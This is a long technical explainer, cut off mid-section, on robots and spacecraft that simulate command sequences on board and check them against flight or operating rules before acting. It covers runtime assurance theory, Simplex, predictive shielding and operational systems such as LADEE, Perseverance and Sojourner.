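# Robots that simulate commands on board and check them against operating rules before acting

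## How a robot checks a command by simulating it first

Some robots simulate commands before carrying them out. A person or another program sends the robot a command sequence, a list of instructions to carry out in order. An on-board simulator, a model of the robot and its surroundings that runs on the robot's own computers, predicts what the instructions would do. Software on the robot then compares the prediction with a set of operating rules, which are stated limits on what the robot may do or which states it may enter, such as a minimum battery charge. The software lets the robot act only if the prediction stays within these limits.

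Simulating commands before acting on them is most attractive where nobody can step in. A lander on Mars may work through hours or days of commands without supervision, and a mistake can do damage before anyone on Earth hears of it. Spaceflight also has the longest history of writing operating rules down. NASA missions call them flight rules. In *Checking Flight Rules with TRACECONTRACT*, Barringer, Havelund and colleagues describe an entry as having a title, the rule, the reason for it, a severity class, and a note on where it is checked, which may be the spacecraft's own software, the ground software or an operator's procedure. The International Space Station had thousands of flight rules when Bell, Kortenkamp and Zaientz wrote *Real-time monitoring of ECLSS flight rules* during the Space Shuttle era. The rules were all kept in Microsoft Word documents, and trained flight controllers monitored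 them by hand. An on-board check needs the same rules in a form that a program can evaluate.

### The loop, step by step

Few systems contain every part of the loop. *On-board Timeline Validation and Repair*, by Fox, Long and colleagues, describes a prototype from around 2006 for the European Space Agency that had nearly all of them. The prototype used an emulated flight processor on the ground to run the flight software of Beagle 2, a small lander lost on arrival at Mars in December 2003.

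The loop starts when a new command sequence arrives and the lander's software passes all of it to the checker before running the first command. The checker also needs the lander's current state: the battery charge, the temperatures, the arm's position, and which instruments work. The current state matters because the ground team wrote the sequence the day before, from a forecast, and an instrument may have failed since then without anyone on Earth knowing. Fox and colleagues included such a failure in their test cases.

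The checker then simulates the commands using a model that describes each activity by the conditions it needs and the effects it has. It applies the effects in order, so each activity starts from the state the previous one left, and it also runs continuous models of incoming solar power and battery drain. It has to check the whole predicted path against the rules, because a battery charge that falls below its minimum at dawn breaks a rule even if it recovers by noon. The power curves are nonlinear, so the prototype searches each interval for points where a curve crosses its threshold.

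Designs differ most in what they do when the simulation predicts that a command will break a rule. The simplest response is to refuse the command and stop. Wattoo, Vitis and colleagues (2024), in *RABIT, a Robot Arm Bug Intervention Tool for Self-Driving Labs*, chose this for a chemistry laboratory where a robot arm carries vials between machines. The chemists there had recommended it, though the paper acknowledges that stopping can itself be dangerous if it leaves the arm holding a volatile substance where somebody can bump into it. The Beagle 2 prototype instead removes activities from the sequence until the rest fits.

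A robot can also ask a human. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built SafeGate for robots that take orders in plain English through a large language model. It authorizes a command, rejects it, or defers to a person when it lacks a critical fact, such as the child's age when the order is to bring hot coffee to somebody's daughter. SafeGate has explicit rules but no physics simulator at the gate; a language model lists the hazards and fixed logic decides. *Command Errors*, an undated explainer on spacecraft commanding, recommends something similar for checks on the ground. Many rules there have the form "don't execute command X in condition Y". If a checker finds X but can't evaluate Y, it should report that so another part of the ground system can follow it up.

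The checker keeps monitoring after it accepts a command, because the command or the world can change before the robot acts (the time-of-check gap). The survey *Physical AI* (2026) argues that checking a plan in advance cannot replace protection at the level of individual commands once conditions change. RABIT computes the expected state after each action, reads the actual state from the devices, and raises an alert if the two differ. In the Beagle 2 prototype, the flight software calls the checker every ten seconds, and the checker can simulate the rest of the sequence again from the latest state. If it predicts a failure many hours away, it logs the problem and waits, because earlier activities often use less power than their cautious estimates and the problem may disappear. Fox and colleagues thought that reacting too early could do as much harm as not reacting.

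### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rover has 60% charge, and a rule requires it to keep at least 20%. It receives a sequence of three commands.

| Command | Cost in points | Charge afterwards if run alone from 60% | Charge afterwards in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to a rock | 25 | 35% | 35% |
| Move the arm | 10 | 50% | 25% |
| Heat the instruments | 10 | 50% | 15% |

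Each command passes easily when checked alone, but the full sequence would leave the rover's battery at 15% charge, which breaks the rule. To catch the violation before the rover moves, the check has to simulate each command starting from the charge predicted at the end of the previous one.

Weaker checks would catch the problem later. A monitor that only reads the battery would read 60%, then 35%, then 25%, and would trip halfway through the heating. A monitor that checks one command ahead from a fresh reading would do better by blocking the heater from starting, but by then the rover would have driven off and used charge, and it might face a cold night with the heater off. The check on the full sequence rejects it before the rover moves, while the battery still holds 60% and all the options are still available.

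It also shows what would repair the plan. Dropping any one of the three commands brings the rover back within the rule, so the arithmetic alone cannot determine which to drop. In the Beagle 2 prototype, ground staff rank the activities in advance and the software removes the lowest-ranked first. If two rank equally, it removes the one that needs more resources. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes a checker that handles the same problem in a different setting. It splits a spoken or written instruction into parts, looks for hazards that arise only when individually acceptable parts combine, and removes the smallest set of parts that breaks the combination. If it cannot find such a set, it removes every part involved.

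### Kinds of operating rule

The battery floor is a resource limit. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by engineers at the Aerospace Corporation, counts limits on power, fuel and heat as resource limits. Real missions use such rules. Slides from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory list minimum and maximum battery charge among the constraints that operators set for the Perseverance rover.

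State limits restrict quantities such as position, speed or temperature. One of the flight rules that Barringer and colleagues collected from three lunar missions forbids switching on an instrument while any temperature sensor reads below −20 °C. A current reading is enough to check this rule for a command about to run, but checking a command due in six hours requires a predicted temperature.

Ordering rules set the order of commands and the minimum time between them. For example, a radio amplifier must warm up for 300 seconds before the transmitter that feeds it is turned on. A program can often check such a rule from the time-stamped list of commands, without simulation. Sometimes the check also requires the state of the machine. *LabEvolver* (2026), a system for laboratory robots, blocks the arm from taking the pH meter while still holding a test tube. Some ordering rules reflect good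 practice more than physical necessity. On Beagle 2, the cameras were to photograph a rock before the grinder touched it. Fox and colleagues kept such rules separate from the logical ones because operators may want to relax them in exceptional circumstances.

Forbidden zones are regions that the robot must not enter or point into. The small satellite in the Aerospace Corporation paper had to keep the axis of its sensor at least 45 degrees from the Sun. Barringer and colleagues left a similar rule, that an instrument must never point into the Sun, out of their checker and suggested using a simulator for it. Such rules are hard to check from the list of commands alone, because a sensor can sweep across the Sun while turning from one permitted direction to another, even if no command points it there.

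### Explicit and implicit monitoring

Both methods of checking have names in runtime assurance, the branch of engineering that deals with monitors that can block, change or replace a controller's commands. Hobbs and colleagues define an explicit monitor as one that uses a mathematical expression, typically an inequality, to specify exactly which states are acceptable. They define an implicit monitor as one that projects the vehicle's state forward in time to predict whether it will stay within its constraints. An on-board simulator that runs a command sequence ahead of time is therefore an implicit monitor.

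A car approaching a wall shows the difference. The example comes from an earlier tutorial with the same first author, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so it satisfies the rule "do not hit the wall", yet no action can save it. To be safe it must still be able to stop. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the speed and *a* the strongest braking, the car needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop, so it is safe exactly when

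*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

An explicit monitor evaluates this inequality. An implicit monitor simulates a car braking fully from the current position and speed, then checks whether it stops before the wall. Both give the same answer here, but evaluating the inequality takes far less computation.

The formula exists only because the car is so simple. For a machine with many moving parts, finding one can be intractable, and the formulas engineers do find tend to be too cautious, ruling out many safe states. A simulation of limited length is usually still feasible, and when the robot or its surroundings change, engineers can update the model's parameters without deriving a new formula. But predictions tend to get less accurate as the horizon (how far ahead the simulation runs) gets longer, so designers keep a margin between the predicted path and the limit.

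The word "implicit" is used for two different checks, and the 2026 definition is loose enough to cover both. In the tutorial, the implicit monitor simulates a backup maneuver, such as braking hard, to see whether it could still rescue the vehicle. The checker in the rover example simulates the commands themselves to see what would happen if the robot followed them. Testing the backup makes sense when a pilot or a neural network is in control, because nobody knows its next moves in advance. With a stored sequence, the checker can simulate the commands directly because they are already in memory.

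Working systems combine the methods. RABIT checks every action against explicit preconditions, such as the rule that a device's door must be open before the arm reaches in. It runs its simulator only for arm movements, to check whether the arm's path runs into a machine, a wall or the floor. Without the simulator, it can check only whether the target location is free, not whether the arm would hit something on the way.

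### Firmware limits, planners and engineering simulators

Limits built into a single device's software, such as a laboratory hotplate's maximum temperature, differ from the check described here. Spacecraft have such limits too. According to *The Carruthers Mission Concept and Performance* (2026), the Carruthers spacecraft stores time-tagged command sequences on board, and if it exceeds a critical limit, it turns toward the Sun in a slow roll and, if necessary, powers down its payload. This response begins only after the limit has been exceeded and involves no prediction. A device's limits also cover only that device. Wattoo and colleagues point out that an arm's firmware may reject coordinates that would drive the arm into the ground but still allow a collision with a second arm.

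A planner also uses a model to look ahead, but it does so to choose what to do, whereas a checker judges a sequence that came from somewhere else. Perseverance's On Board Planner, for example, decides on the rover when activities should run. It entered primary operations on October 5, 2023, as Parjan and Gaines (2024) report in *In OBP We Trust*. The roboticist Alan Winfield, who built a small robot with a simulator of the kind a checker uses, wrote in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that the simulator acts as a governor on the robot's controller and "tells it what not to do". The distinction is less clear when a checker may also repair the sequences it refuses. The Beagle 2 prototype could fill gaps in a damaged sequence, though only with experiments that ground staff had written beforehand, plus simple linking movements.

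A simulator on the robot can start from measured values and can still refuse a command. Simulators that engineers use before deployment may contain the same equations, but they have to assume the state in which the robot will receive the command. In *Sunrise III* (2025), engineers ran the command timelines for a balloon-borne solar observatory through a software simulator to check their consistency and timing, had peers review the scripts, and then executed them on the flight hardware on the ground. Such offline testing finds mistakes in the commands, but it leaves the robot's future state uncertain. Ground teams therefore plan for bad cases, which reduces the robot's working time. Fox and colleagues cite an estimate that Sojourner, the first Mars rover, spent at least half its time idle, either because it had finished its command list early or because a failure had put it into safe mode.

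### Separate fields

Evidence on these checks comes from space operations, aviation, surgical robots, laboratory automation and, most recently, robots driven by language models. For example, *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* describes a framework that computes the robot's dynamics in real time to estimate what a control command will do before it takes physical effect.

These fields rarely cite one another. Obi and colleagues review only earlier work on robots that run on language models, and nothing from spaceflight. Fox and colleagues, writing twenty years earlier, cite only papers on planning, robots and space missions. The 2021 tutorial is one exception, with examples from cars, walking robots, aircraft, spacecraft and manipulator arms. It also has a sidebar listing the many names used for runtime assurance. Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in a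 footnote to *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* that their community has not agreed whether to say "runtime verification" or "runtime monitoring". Anyone searching for this literature has to try both terms, as well as "safety filter", "shield", "guardrail", "consequence engine" and "safety gate".

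## What theory says a simulated check can guarantee

Passing a simulated check can mathematically guarantee that a command sequence will not break a rule, but only if the prediction error stays below a known bound and a few other assumptions hold. Most of the theory comes from control engineering, which usually checks controllers that issue a new command many times a second, but the mathematics also applies to stored sequences.

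### The check as a mathematical statement

The check starts from *x̂*(0), the robot's estimate of its own state. A state is a list of numbers such as position, speed and battery charge. The command sequence is *u*(0), *u*(1), …, *u*(*N*−1), and the model is a function *f* that takes a state and a command and returns the next state. Running the simulator means applying *f* repeatedly:

*x̂*(*k*+1) = *f*(*x̂*(*k*), *u*(*k*)).

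Each rule divides the possible states into allowed and forbidden ones. The runtime assurance tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues expresses a rule as a function that is zero or positive in the allowed states. If two aircraft must stay 30 meters apart, the function is their separation in meters minus 30. Ordering rules fit the same form once the state includes some memory. For the radio amplifier's warm-up rule, the state needs a clock that starts when the amplifier turns on.

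Let *dᵢ*(*k*) be the distance from the predicted state at step *k* to the nearest state that breaks rule *i*, and let *e*(*k*) be the largest possible prediction error at that step, in the same units. The checker accepts the sequence only if

*dᵢ*(*k*) ≥ *e*(*k*) for every rule *i* and every step *k* from 0 to *N*.

If a sequence passes the check, every forbidden state is at least *e*(*k*) away from the robot's predicted state. The real robot is within *e*(*k*) of that prediction, so it is not in a forbidden state. A sequence that fails the check may still be harmless, because real errors are usually well below the worst case. A larger margin produces more of these false alarms.

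A simulator also computes the robot's state only at separate moments, so it can miss the robot clipping a corner between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider sampled points good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest shorter time steps or a tighter limit where they are not. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to calculate the extra margin for a tighter limit from the fastest rate at which the state can change and the length of a time step. A robot that moves at up to 1 meter per second and is checked every 0.1 seconds would need up to 0.1 meters of extra margin.

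### How prediction error grows

The checker needs a value for *e*(*k*), and two properties of the model supply one. Suppose that two states a small distance apart are at most *L* times as far apart after the model applies the same command to both. Suppose also that the real robot, starting from any state, ends each step within a distance *w* of where the model puts it. The error after the next step then has two parts: the old error, stretched by at most *L*, and a new error of at most *w*. So

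*e*(*k*+1) ≤ *L*·*e*(*k*) + *w*.

Applying this *k* times gives

*e*(*k*) ≤ *Lᵏ*·*e*(0) + *w*·(*Lᵏ* − 1)/(*L* − 1)

when *L* is not 1, and *e*(0) + *kw* when it is.

For example, if *L* = 1.1, the starting error is 0.05 meters and *w* = 0.02 meters, the bound grows from about 0.45 meters after 10 steps to 1.48 meters after 20. If the predicted path keeps 0.8 meters clear of every obstacle, a 10-step sequence passes, but the checker must refuse or split a 20-step sequence.

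| Case (illustrative) | Bound after 20 steps | Longest sequence that fits in 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.48 m | 14 steps |
| Perfect starting position | 1.15 m | 16 steps |
| Model error *w* halved | 0.91 m | 18 steps |
| *L* = 1 instead of 1.1 | 0.45 m | 37 steps |

A perfect position sensor adds only two steps here, while preventing each step from magnifying earlier errors adds 23. A feedback controller, which keeps steering the robot back toward its planned path, can do this by bringing *L* below 1. The bound then levels off, and with *L* = 0.9 and the other numbers unchanged, it never exceeds 0.2 meters.

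Splitting works because the robot can measure its position again halfway, which resets the error to 0.05 meters. But by then the robot may be as much as 0.45 meters from its originally planned position, so the second half needs a new simulation from the measured position, and that simulation may fail. The robot must also be able to wait safely at the halfway point.

### What happens after the last command

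The acceptance condition covers only steps 0 to *N*. A sequence could pass the check and still end like the car two feet from the wall, which has broken no rule yet but will hit the wall whatever command comes next.

However long a simulation runs, it doesn't cover what happens after it ends. The standard solution is to find a set of states in which a known, simple controller can keep the robot within the rules indefinitely, which Hobbs and colleagues call a backup set. For a ground vehicle, the set might contain every state in which the vehicle is parked somewhere safe. An airplane can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft inspecting a satellite can coast around it on an ellipse that never comes too close. If the simulated path obeys the rules and ends in the backup set, a finite simulation proves safety for all later time, to the extent that the model is correct.

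That proof requires only one working fallback, at the end of the path. Requiring a working fallback from every predicted state is stricter, and it protects against interruptions. Suppose the robot drifts off its predicted path at step 7 of 20, or a person walks in front of it. The robot can no longer follow the planned sequence and needs a safe action from where it is. If the checker has already simulated a stop from each predicted state, with enough margin for the drift, the robot has a fallback ready at every step. This stricter check requires many more simulations and rejects some sequences that would have ended well.

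### Simplex

The best-known design with a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed in the 1990s. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation written under Sha, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Simplex has three components. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and nothing has to be proved about it. A simpler backup controller can keep the machine safe, though perhaps slowly or clumsily. A decision module checks the high-performance controller's proposed commands and switches to the backup when a command could make the machine unsafe. It can also switch back once the system is safe and stable, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching back immediately may make the module alternate repeatedly between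 the two controllers, which wears out actuators. Some designs therefore keep the backup running until a separate release condition is met, such as a human operator handing back control.

The switch to the backup controller depends on knowing which states are recoverable. From a recoverable state, the backup keeps the machine within its rules and in recoverable states from then on. The decision module has to switch while the machine is still in a recoverable state, because after that the backup may be unable to keep it within its rules.

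Engineers can calculate the region in advance, in which case Simplex has explicit rules and a fallback but needs no simulator on the robot. For complex machines, this calculation is difficult in the same way as deriving other explicit formulas. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the guarantees of switching tests that need little computation also depend on how accurate the underlying mathematical certificates are.

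*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks made during operation can replace an advance proof that the backup controller is safe. This lets engineers use backups that work well but are hard to analyze, including neural networks. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft. The controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still provably prevented collisions.

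### Simulating the fallback itself

Model predictive shielding uses a simulator to decide when to switch to a fallback controller. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, Bastani (2019) designed it for controllers learned by trial and error, which may perform well without any assurance of safety. Before each command, the algorithm simulates that command and then the fallback from the resulting state. If the fallback reaches a safe resting state within *N* steps and obeys the rules on the way, the command goes ahead. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

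The safety proof is by induction. The robot starts in a recoverable state. If the algorithm approves a command, the next state is recoverable, because the simulation has just shown a recovery from it. If the algorithm refuses, the robot takes the first step of a recovery that the previous check found, and the rest of that recovery is still available. If computing time runs out before the simulation finishes, the algorithm can safely refuse the command.

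Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that balances a pole while rolling to the right. The rule limited the pole's tilt to 0.15 radians, about 9 degrees. In the first test, the learned controller never broke the rule on its own, and the shield only reduced how far the cart travelled. Bastani then ran the same controller for 1,000 steps, though it had trained on runs of only 200. In this longer test, the pole was always within its limit with the shield and almost never without it.

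The experiment falls slightly outside the theory because the method for finding safe resting states assumes that polynomials describe the robot's motion. That isn't true of the cart and pole, so Bastani used a polynomial approximation, acknowledging that the formal guarantee then no longer holds and relying on the approximation being very accurate. Models learned from data are also inexact. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) accounts for this by simulating a region of uncertainty around the fallback path instead of a single line. This gives safety with high probability, which is weaker than Bastani's theorem but better suited to such models.

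Gatekeeper, a method from the University of Michigan, examines a whole planned path, which makes it closer to a check on a command sequence. Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2022), in *gatekeeper*, tested it on a quadrotor that sensed obstacles as it flew. The algorithm builds a candidate path that follows the plan up to some switching time and the fallback after that. The candidate is valid if it obeys the rules throughout and ends in the backup set. The algorithm tries different switching times, and when it finds a valid candidate, the robot commits to it. If a later search finds none, the robot stays on the path it last committed to, which already ends in a fallback. Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, prove that a robot that starts with one valid path stays within its rules from then on.

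Gatekeeper can therefore accept part of a plan. In the example with 0.8 meters of clearance, it could approve the first 12 of the 20 steps followed by a stop, if the stop takes at most two steps and keeps the same clearance. A checker that only accepts or refuses whole sequences would have refused all 20 steps, and the robot would not have moved.

The choice of switching time matters. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, prove that model predictive shielding is a special case of gatekeeper that tries only one switching time, the next update. They compared the two in simulation, along with a third method that adjusts each command just enough to keep the fallback available. A robot had to travel down a narrow hallway, where the only refuge was a pocket in the side wall, while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through at 3 meters per second, twice the robot's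 top speed.

Gatekeeper let the robot follow its plan 87.5% of the time, and the robot reached its goal. The robot followed its plan 55.3% of the time with model predictive shielding and 28.8% with the third method, and did not reach the goal with either. Both methods kept sending it back to the pocket because they tested whether it could still retreat soon after a step forward, even when carrying on would have been safe. A check on the fallback can therefore raise false alarms about a good plan. Gatekeeper avoided many of these by checking up to 10 seconds ahead along the plan, which also gives prediction errors longer to grow. Kim and colleagues list model accuracy and fallback quality as limits on all three methods.

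### One simulated path or every possible path

A single simulation shows only whether one path is safe. Suppose a drone's predicted path passes a pole with 1 meter to spare, and gusts could push the drone 1.2 meters off course. The simulated path is safe, but the drone could still hit the pole.

Reachability analysis computes the set of all states the robot could reach, given limits on the disturbances. If the set contains no forbidden state, every path within those limits is safe. The error bound *e*(*k*) is a crude version of the same idea, in which the robot could be anywhere inside a ball around each predicted state. A proper reachable set might be long in the direction of travel and narrow across it, so the robot can pass through gaps that the ball would rule out.

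Better shapes take much more computation. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a family of methods, handles nonlinear motion and disturbances, but engineers commonly solve its equations on a grid of states. With 100 grid points for each state variable, a robot with four variables needs 100 million points, and one with eight needs 10 quadrillion. Kim and colleagues computed a set this way for a four-variable robot as a reference for their comparison, but they say the approach takes too much computation to use in real time on complex machines.

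Designers can do the heavy computation before deployment. *Towards Provably Not-at-Fault Control of Autonomous Robots in Arbitrary Dynamic Environments* (2019) computes reachable sets offline for a family of standard maneuvers, each of which includes a fail-safe ending. The robot then only has to compare the stored sets with the predicted positions of obstacles. This suits a robot that repeats similar movements. For an arbitrary list of commands, simulating the path with an error margin is often the only practical choice, and the guarantee depends on how well the margin covers the actual error.

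### A driving monitor that also checks the mission

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, June 2026) describes a monitor that has most parts of the check: incoming commands, a predictive model and explicit rules. The commands are high-level driving instructions that arrive one at a time, and the car is simulated.

Under the rules, the car must keep a minimum distance and time to any collision and stay clear of the road's edge. It must also visit required checkpoints, avoid restricted zones and finish within a fuel budget. For each command, the monitor predicts the car's state and mission progress up to *H* steps ahead. It rejects the command at the first predicted step that breaks a rule or makes the mission impossible. A fallback controller then slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

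Tsai and Hariri injected faults into the mission commands, such as an instruction to bypass a checkpoint, and ran each method 108 times.

| Method | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Checks mission rules in the current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Predicts collisions and road safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% |
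| Simplex for collisions and road safety | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Predicts both driving safety and mission | 73% | 59% | 15% |

The monitor that read only the current state detected 41% of the faults, but its alarms came after the damage, so robots completed no more missions than they did with no monitor. With the full monitor, they completed 52% of missions at a horizon of one step, 72% at four, and 73% at six or eight.

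The evidence on false alarms is weaker. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on the horizon, but the rate did not rise or fall steadily as the horizon grew. The mission success rates in that test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests that each horizon was tested in only six runs, too few to show which horizon is best.

In all 30 episodes where the full monitor failed, the fallback had taken over but was insufficient. Detection was late or absent in only nine of them. The theory would predict this, because the algorithm simulates the proposed command but never the fallback, so it can detect a bad command too late for slowing down to help. It also uses fixed safety thresholds, with no margin that grows with the horizon. Tsai and Hariri recommend stronger recovery control and replanning. They did not test another remedy that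 Bastani's approach suggests, which is to approve a command only if the fallback would still work afterwards.

### Predicting from a model of events

Some rules concern only which events happen and in what order, not distances or speeds. *Predictive Varanus* (Ferrando, Luckcuck and Ribeiro, 2026) applies predictive runtime verification to such rules. It uses a notation called Communicating Sequential Processes to model which events can follow which, and temporal logic to express rules such as "the mission eventually completes".

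After each event, the monitor checks whether the model allows it and rejects it if not. Otherwise, the monitor considers every continuation the model still allows and returns one of three verdicts. The rule is certain to hold if all continuations satisfy it, certain to fail if all violate it, and undecided otherwise. This resembles reachability analysis more than simulation because the verdict covers all these continuations.

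The test case was a rover inspecting radiation levels in a simulated nuclear waste store. In the model, the rover can only return to the entrance and abort after a high reading, so the monitor could report that the mission would not be completed two events before the abort occurred. On a trouble-free mission, it confirmed at event 17 that the rover would cover every waypoint, while a monitor without prediction would have waited until event 25. Prediction did not produce an earlier verdict when the outcome remained uncertain until the last event. The 27 runs gave the expected verdicts, but in a second set of tests the computing time per event rose steeply with the size of the model.

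Predictive Varanus monitors events that have already happened and blocks nothing; Ferrando and colleagues leave intervention to future work. In principle, the same calculation could be used to screen a proposed command by adding it to the history and checking whether a violation then becomes certain. This check would be lenient, because it would allow any command that left at least one possible future without a violation. The verdicts also hold only while the robot behaves as the model describes. If a wheel jammed and the model did not include that fault, the monitor would not predict it, and would detect it only if it produced an event that the model forbids.

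### How the assumptions fail

All these guarantees depend on a correct state estimate, a valid error bound, complete rules and a working fallback. Any of these can fail even when the mathematics is correct.

Suppose the robot in the 10-step example has slipped on a ramp, and its initial position error is 0.5 meters instead of 0.05. The bound after 10 steps should then be 1.62 meters. The checker still uses a bound of 0.45 meters, so it accepts the sequence with 0.8 meters of clearance, and the robot may hit something. Much of the theory does not address this problem. Bastani assumes accurate perception, and *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2019) assumes that sensors work perfectly within their range. An estimate that was correct during the check can also go out of date before the robot acts.

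The error bound comes from measurements under particular conditions. If engineers measured *w* = 0.02 meters on a dry floor and a wet floor makes it 0.05, the 10-step bound rises to 0.93 meters, and the accepted sequence is again unsafe. The check itself would not reveal the change, but comparing each predicted state with the measured one might. Hobbs and colleagues state that when a real system deviates significantly from its model, guarantees derived from the model are invalid.

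A checker cannot enforce a rule that nobody wrote. The monitors on Tsai and Hariri's highway that checked only for collisions and road safety detected none of the mission faults, because a car can skip a checkpoint without hitting anything. Likewise, a laboratory arm with rules about walls and machines, but none about acceleration, could spill an open vial while carrying it along a collision-free path.

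A fallback can fail physically, as when a car's braking plan assumes dry asphalt but the road is icy. It can also fail in software. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the backup controller and the decision module both run correctly in every control cycle. The original design protects against faults in the high-performance controller, but if the operating system that all three components share crashes, the backup stops too.

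## Systems in service on spacecraft, Mars rovers and fighter aircraft

Operational systems usually split the checking between the ground and the vehicle. People and computers on the ground examine the whole command sequence, sometimes with a detailed simulator. Software on the vehicle then checks smaller pieces, often one command or movement at a time, using measurements that the ground team did not have when it wrote the sequence.

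| System | What it checks | Where it runs | Does it predict? | Response to a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LADEE flight rule checker | A whole command sequence | Ground | Tracks settings, but no physics | Reports the error to operators |
| Sojourner command handlers | Each command just before it runs | Rover | No | Abort the command |
| Perseverance Rover Collision Model | The next arm movement or laser firing | Rover | Yes, the arm's path | Stops the activity |
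| Perseverance On-Board Planner | A plan of activities for a day or more | Rover | Yes, energy, heating and data | Delays or drops the activity |
| Auto GCAS on the F-16 | The aircraft's present course | Aircraft | Yes, seconds ahead | Flies a recovery maneuver |

None of these systems takes in a whole command sequence, simulates it on board, and accepts or rejects it according to the mission's flight rules. The Beagle 2 prototype did something close to that, but only on an emulated processor on the ground. Among the systems in service, Perseverance's On-Board Planner comes closest, because it runs on the rover and predicts the effects of a full plan.

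### LADEE's checker on the ground

NASA launched the Lunar Atmosphere and Dust Environment Explorer (LADEE) in September 2013 on a seven-month mission to study the Moon's thin atmosphere and the dust in it. Staff at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote new command sequences and uploaded them daily. *A Flight Rule Checker for the LADEE Lunar Spacecraft* (Kurklu and Havelund, 2020) describes the program that checked these sequences on the ground throughout the mission.

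Each sequence had tens to hundreds of commands, each with a start time, a name and a list of parameters. The sequences contained no loops or conditionals, so the commands could run in only one order. This allowed the engineers to use TraceContract, a software library for runtime verification. Such tools normally read the events that a running program produces and report any that break a rule. The LADEE team instead gave TraceContract a list of planned commands, as if it were a log of past events.

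Kurklu and Havelund illustrate the method with a rule that a device must activate less than 30 time units after receiving power. The example sequence turns on the power at time 100, transmits at 130 and activates the device at 150. The checker records the time of the power command and then looks for an activation, skipping the transmission because it is irrelevant to the rule. The activation comes 50 units after the power command, so the checker reports a violation and identifies the two commands responsible. It would also have reported a violation if the sequence had ended without an activation.

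The engineers programmed 37 flight rules for LADEE and actively used 31. NASA restricts what its staff can publish about a mission, so the paper gives the form of six rules but not their values. Five of them show how much information the checker has to store.

| Rule | What the checker has to remember |
|---|---|
| Issue no more than *N* commands per second | How many commands share the current time stamp |
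| Activate a device within a set period after powering it | When the device received power |
| Do not change a certain value while a component is in a certain mode | The component's mode and the present value |
| Do not activate one feature while another is shutting down | When the shutdown starts and how long it takes |
| The parameters of certain commands must satisfy a formula | Nothing beyond the command itself |

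The earlier study by Barringer and colleagues gives real examples of rules from three lunar missions, including LADEE. One rule allowed at most five commands per second. Another required a one-second wait after changing the mode of the attitude control system, which points the spacecraft, before sending that system any other command. A third prohibited firing the main thrusters while the spacecraft was holding a precise direction. On LCROSS, a mission that preceded LADEE, the spacecraft had to go through a coarser mode when switching from facing the Sun to a precise star-guided mode.

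The checker uses a very simple simulation to apply the rules about modes. It starts with the mode that operators expect the spacecraft to be in, and updates it whenever a command in the sequence would change it. It therefore checks the 40th command against the mode that the first 39 should have produced. But it has no model of battery charge, temperature or motion, so it could not have caught the battery violation in the rover example. It also relies on a starting state entered by an operator, which may be out of date if a fault has occurred.

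The evidence that the checker was useful is one person's recollection. The person responsible for LADEE's command sequences told Kurklu and Havelund that it found errors in "perhaps every other command sequencing cycle". With one cycle a day, that would be about a hundred cycles with errors over the mission. Nobody reports how serious the errors were. Some could have been minor, since the checker issued only a warning when a command broke its rule against start times with fractions of a second.

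Coding the rules in this library was fairly easy. It was harder to find suitable programming patterns and work out which command parameters corresponded to the terms in the English rules. Mission teams have traditionally written such checkers in general-purpose languages such as MATLAB or Python, where small mistakes are easy to make. Barringer and colleagues include a MATLAB program for the thruster rule as an example of the older approach. Its loop stops one entry before the end of the command log, so the program would miss a forbidden thruster firing in the last command unless the log ended with a dummy entry.

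LADEE also had a separate limit checker on board, which compared telemetry with thresholds, combined the results with simple logic, and could start a stored command sequence in response. Like the limits on the Carruthers spacecraft, it involved no prediction. Some missions deliberately duplicate rules. Barringer and colleagues describe flight rules that exist both in software and in operators' written procedures, so that each backs up the other.

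### Sojourner's checks before each command

Sojourner, the 10-kilogram rover that landed on Mars in July 1997, checked commands on board with very little computing power. Its processor was a 1970s design, and the rover had so little electrical power that it could not drive and use its radio at the same time.

The rover first checked a sequence when it arrived from the lander, which relayed messages from Earth. *Mars Pathfinder Rover Vehicle Software Design Document* (Morrison, Nguyen and Mishkin, 1996) explains that the rover immediately read the whole sequence for errors. If it found any, it rejected the sequence and asked the lander to send it again, in case the radio link had corrupted it. If the sequence was still faulty after several attempts, the rover accepted it and ran the valid commands.

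This first check covered whether the commands were well formed. Whether the rover could safely carry them out depended on its state, which it checked immediately before each command. Morrison and Nguyen, in *On-Board Software for the Mars Pathfinder Microrover*, list the steps that the software followed for each command:

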